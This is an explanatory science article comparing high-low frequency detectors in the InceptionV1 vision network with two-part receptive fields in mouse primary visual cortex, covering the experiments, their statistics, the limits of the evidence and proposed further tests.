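InceptionV1 mostly builds its high-low frequency detectors by combining units that detect fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, with the two kinds on opposite sides, rather than from earlier units that already detect a contrast in a particular direction. The strongest inputs to every detector come from the same two groups of units, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures.

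Schubert and colleagues checked this by factorizing the weights. If W(u, p) is the weight from input unit u at position p, they approximated it as

W(u, p) ≈ a_H(u) · s_H(p) + a_L(u) · s_L(p)

The lists a_H and a_L give each input unit's non-negative share in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. The maps s_H and s_L show where each group excites the detector (positive values) or inhibits it (negative values). When the researchers presented patterns with a single frequency, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The two maps were nearly opposite, so where one group excites the detector, the other inhibits it.

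A simplified detector shows how this works. Let H be 1 for a fine patch and 0 for a coarse one, and let L be the reverse. The detector's output is

ReLU(H_left − L_left − H_right + L_right)

| Image | Output | Output of the mirror-image detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | 2 | 0 |
| Coarse on the left, fine on the right | 0 | 2 |
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | 0 | 0 |

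A later unit that adds the two outputs will respond to a vertical boundary whichever side has the finer detail. This is the exclusive-or function again, since the unit must respond only when the two sides differ. Many units in InceptionV1's next layer combine the detectors in this way. Of the 20 units there with the strongest weights from the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. These eight also use edges, differences in colour and the ends of lines. Some have negative weights from the detectors at certain places, so they respond less if the surface is broken there.

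The weights between these layers of InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate stage, which could make the two groups look cleaner. But the researchers found similar groups in networks without that stage. They also found individual high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network's layers. A version of AlexNet trained to recognize places also had some candidates. The article presents selected examples and includes no untrained networks, so it shows that the feature recurs but not how much it depends on training.

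At the end of their paper, Schubert and colleagues suggest that frequency detection may be common in natural vision as well. They offer this as a guess and don't name a species, brain area or measurement that would confirm it.

### Twenty images for one mouse neuron

The mouse study began with a different question about how much an image can change and still excite the same neuron. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022) presented an early form of the result at a conference in Lisbon, under the title *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. As the title suggests, they were interested in neurons that tolerate shifts of a pattern in only part of their receptive field.

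For the full study, Ding and colleagues recorded from an upper layer of V1 while mice viewed photographs, and fitted networks to predict the responses. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.71 after allowing for noise. As in other inception loops, the researchers then used the model to make images and showed them to the same neurons. But they made 20 images per neuron instead of one, by minimizing

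(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and r* is the predicted response to the neuron's most exciting image. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85% of that response. The second rewards a larger distance d, measured in pixels, between the two most similar images in the set.

Maximizing the smallest distance between images, rather than the average, prevents them from forming clusters. Suppose four images can lie anywhere on a line from 0 to 10. The average distance is 6.7 with two images at each end and 5.6 with even spacing, so maximizing the average would favor clusters. The smallest distance is 0 with the clusters and 3.3 with even spacing.

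The method gave the expected results for simulated cells. The 20 images for a simple cell were nearly identical, and those for a complex cell showed the same stripes in different positions. Some mouse neurons resembled one of these types. Others responded strongly to almost any crop of a particular texture. For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across the set while the rest looked like different crops of one texture. The Bernstein Network, an organization for computational neuroscience, compares the textured part to a bird's plumage and the fixed part to the mouth and nose on a face, which have to be in the right places.

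### Testing the two parts in mice

To test this description, Ding and colleagues built new images from the formula

image = m_V · T + m_F · E

T is a random crop from a texture optimized for the neuron, and E is the neuron's most exciting image. The masks m_V and m_F divide the receptive field into a variable part and a fixed part. For comparison, the researchers also made images with the texture filling the whole receptive field, which would suit a neuron that tolerates shifts everywhere.

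They showed both kinds to the mice, along with several controls. All the responses in this table come from living neurons.

| Images shown | Average response | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part images | 86% | The 20 varied images |
| Texture across the whole receptive field | 31% | The 20 varied images |
| Most exciting image with random changes | 55% | The 20 varied images |
| Natural patches similar to the most exciting image | 63% | The 20 varied images |
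| Most exciting image with the fixed part masked | 74% | The most exciting image |
| Most exciting image with the variable part masked | 33% | The most exciting image |
| Two-part images with random natural patches in the fixed part | 55% | The two-part images |
| Two-part images with other neurons' textures in the variable part | 74% | The two-part images |

The two-part images reached 86% of the response to the 20 varied images, and the whole-field textures reached 31%. This difference is the main evidence that only part of the receptive field tolerates shifts. Since the varied images reached about 75% of the response to the most exciting image, the two-part images would reach roughly 65% of that response and the whole-field textures 23%.

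The randomly changed images and the natural patches were closer to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20 varied images were, yet they produced weaker responses. The neurons' tolerance therefore depends on the kind of change, not just its size. The masking tests probably understate how much each part matters, because some of the masked part remained visible around the edges.

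In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers chose neurons whose images varied more than usual, so the percentages do not describe a random sample of V1. In the other five mice, they chose at random from the reliable, well-predicted neurons, and the results held there too.

Ding and colleagues also considered whether the two parts could be an artifact. If the microscope mixed light from two neighbouring cells, one might contribute the fixed part and the other the texture. To check this, the team fitted models to electrode recordings of 364 neurons in the same layer of V1. These neurons tolerated shifts to a similar degree, and their tolerance did not depend on how much spikes from other cells contaminated a recording. Models fitted only to trials with little eye movement also gave similar results. The two parts did not match the usual division of a receptive field into a centre and a surround.

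Another possibility is that the two-part description succeeds only because it is more flexible than a single texture. In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the April 2025 preprint of the study, Ding, Tran and colleagues tested two alternatives in the model. Allowing both parts to vary, each with its own texture, produced only 69% of the predicted response to the two-part images. Superimposing a texture on a fixed pattern across the whole receptive field produced 88% of the response and 75% of the variety. The spatial division therefore improves the description, but its advantage over superimposed patterns is moderate.

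The procedure assigns a variable part to every neuron, even one with very little tolerance. The median index of partial tolerance was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. The mouse neurons vary continuously on this index, so the study does not divide V1 into two-part neurons and others.

### Frequency preferences in the model

The resemblance to InceptionV1 depends on the two parts preferring different frequencies. About 77% of 1,200 randomly selected neurons preferred a higher frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% had the reverse preference. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal preferences under the same procedure.

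This result and the others on frequency and object boundaries came only from the predictive model. The mice saw two-part images that usually contained a difference in frequency, but the researchers did not measure how the living neurons responded when only the frequency of one part changed.

In one of several such tests in the model, they replaced one part of a neuron's preferred image with crops from natural photographs. Higher frequencies in the fixed part went with weaker predicted responses for 79% of neurons, and higher frequencies in the variable part went with stronger responses for 65%. The typical correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09, so the median frequency of a crop explained about 2% or less of the variance. Natural crops also differ in many other ways, such as the position of their edges, which could hide a stronger effect of frequency.

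In another test, the researchers searched more than a million crops of bird photographs in which people had marked the bird's outline. For about half the neurons, the division between the two parts matched the outline significantly better in the crops that most excited the neuron than in random crops. For about 5%, the match was significantly worse.

The researchers then replaced the bird and the background with stripes, keeping the outline. The stripes could differ in frequency, orientation, both or neither.

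| Most exciting image for the neuron | Share of mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| The same stripes everywhere | 0.9% |
| Stripes that differ only in frequency | 39.2% |
| Stripes that differ only in orientation | 21.6% |
| Stripes that differ in both | 38.3% |

Of the mouse neurons, 99.1% preferred an image with a boundary, but neurons with no preference would do so about 75% of the time, because three of the four equally large sets of images contained boundaries. The simulated cells are a better comparison, and 83% of the simple cells and 75% of the complex cells preferred images that had the same stripes everywhere, with no boundary. Adding the table's rows shows that 77.5% of mouse neurons preferred a difference in frequency and 59.9% a difference in orientation, compared with the 50% expected without a preference. Frequency matters more, but these neurons evidently also respond to other kinds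 of boundary.

In this test, high-frequency stripes repeated every 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, and low-frequency stripes every 16 to 58 degrees. A person's fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees, so even stripes that count as high-frequency for a mouse would look coarse to us.

### What the wiring analysis can show

Ding and colleagues also studied connections between neurons, using data from the mouse described earlier, in which 75,000 neurons had been imaged and connections mapped with an electron microscope. That mouse had watched videos but had never seen the synthesized images, so the team used a model fitted to its video responses to predict how each neuron would respond to photographs, then fitted a second model to those predictions.

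They tested this indirect method in three other mice. Images from the second model excited their target neurons well, but the neurons' variety indices correlated at only 0.46 with those from the usual method. The index measures how much a neuron's exciting images can vary, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell.

The analysis covered 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving neurons, which formed 706 connected pairs. Because neurons can connect only where they come close to each other, the researchers compared these pairs with 18,162 control pairs, in which the sending neuron's axon passed within 5 micrometres of the other neuron's dendrites without forming a synapse.

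Connected neurons had more similar preferred images than the control pairs. The receiving neuron's variety index was also higher than the sending neuron's by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.14 in the control pairs (p = 0.04), so most of the difference appears even without a connection. Receiving neurons had about the same average index as the control neurons. Among the 19 sending neurons, those with a lower index tended to form more synapses per millimetre that their axons ran alongside dendrites (correlation −0.49). Ding and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a hierarchy within one layer, in which less tolerant neurons send input to more tolerant ones. The effects are small, and 19 sending neurons from one animal are too few to support a general rule with much confidence.

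Even a strong hierarchy would not show that V1 uses InceptionV1's circuit. If it did, inputs that prefer high frequencies would excite a neuron on one side of its receptive field and inhibit it on the other, and inputs that prefer low frequencies would do the reverse. The analysis compared overall tolerance and the similarity of preferred images but did not sort inputs by frequency or position.

It also included only excitatory neurons within one layer, leaving out inputs from other layers and the inhibitory cells that could carry the negative signals. The 706 pairs were shared among 570 receiving neurons, which gives about 1.2 known inputs per neuron, too few to show how a neuron combines different inputs. Ding and colleagues expect a more complete map to allow such tests.

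### How close the match is

The published paper draws the parallel with high-low frequency detectors in its discussion and suggests that the two-part arrangement may be common to biological and artificial vision. The preprint by Ding and colleagues made a stronger claim in its abstract, which states that similar patterns "strongly activate certain units in artificial neural networks" and suggests that universal visual representations govern both kinds of system. But the preprint's main text and methods describe no experiment on network units, and its discussion only cites the 2021 article and calls the resemblance striking. The claim was dropped from the published abstract.

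Eyesmart, a news site for eyecare professionals, quotes Andreas Tolias, one of the study's leaders, as saying that similar detectors in AI models may point to "a fundamental solution for boundary detection". This hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody in these studies measured the same quantity in both the neurons and the units.

The comparison is still better than most analogies. Researchers described the feature in detail in both artificial networks and mice, and the mouse team found the two-part structure with a general method that did not assume it. They were not looking for high-low frequency detectors, so they are less likely to have shaped their analysis to find them. The guess about natural vision came before the mouse results, but it does not count as a tested prediction, because the mouse team did not set out to test it and it was too vague for the results to contradict.

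The findings also differ in several ways.

| | InceptionV1 | Mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| How common the preference is | 15 of the 256 units in one layer | A frequency bias in about 77% of the neurons examined |
| Fine side | Responds to fine texture in most orientations | Accepts shifted crops, but prefers a particular texture |
| Coarse side | Responds to coarse texture in most orientations | Prefers a particular pattern in a fixed position |
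| How the system learned | By classifying labelled photographs | Through evolution and experience, without labels |
| Use of the signal | Feeds units that detect boundaries | Not yet tested |

The most important difference between the network and the mouse is in how they treat the coarse side. In the mouse, the two parts are defined by their difference in strictness, and the coarse part is the stricter one. In the network, the inputs for coarse texture are nearly a mirror image of those for fine texture, so there is no obvious reason for either side to be stricter. The network's detectors might still be stricter on the coarse side, but Schubert and colleagues did not test how they respond when each side shifts separately.

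One mouse result does suggest a similar mechanism. Masking the fixed part left 74% of the response, while filling it with random natural patches left 55%. This difference would be expected if fine detail on the coarse side inhibits the neuron, as it does in InceptionV1. However, the two tests started from different images, and a random patch can differ from the original pattern in many ways besides frequency.

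Like InceptionV1, the predictive model is a convolutional network, and the researchers fitted it using photographs from ImageNet, which also supplied InceptionV1's training images. Some of the frequency preference could therefore come from the model or the photographs rather than from the neurons. The simulated simple and complex cells are a good control, since the same kind of model, fitted with the same kind of photographs, gave them hardly any preference. But they are much simpler than real neurons, so only new recordings could show whether the real neurons have the preference.

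Behavioural evidence provides some indirect support. Mice can use texture to separate an object from its background, and Ding and colleagues cite evidence that people often see regions of higher frequency as objects. These findings suggest that frequency boundaries are useful to animals, but an animal could detect them without neurons like InceptionV1's units.

### Tests in networks, primates and circuits

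Without using animals, researchers could apply the mouse method to every unit in mixed3a by making 20 varied images for each, dividing its receptive field into two parts and measuring the frequency preference of each part. Repeating this in a network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the network's design and the method. If the fifteen detectors differed clearly from other units and resembled mouse neurons on these measures, researchers would have quantitative evidence of a match.

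Ding and colleagues call for work in other species, including primates, whose V1 differs from a mouse's in important ways. An experiment in monkeys could use the patterns that Schubert and colleagues drew for their tuning curves, with the same brightness and contrast on both sides. Researchers would rotate the patterns and vary the ratio of the frequencies, as in the network, and include patterns with only one frequency. If the monkey's visual system resembles InceptionV1, some neurons should respond when the fine texture is on one side but not the other, and their preferred directions should cover the full circle. Neurons at a later stage should respond to the boundary whichever side is finer. The experiment would test these predictions properly if researchers wrote them down before recording from the neurons.

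To test the circuit, researchers would need to measure the preferred frequencies and receptive field locations of many inputs to the same neuron. They could then block the inhibition that fine texture produces on the coarse side. In the simplified detector, this raises the output for uniform fine texture from 0 to 1 but leaves the output for the preferred image at 2. A neuron with the same wiring should therefore begin to respond to uniform fine texture, while its response to its preferred boundary stays the same.
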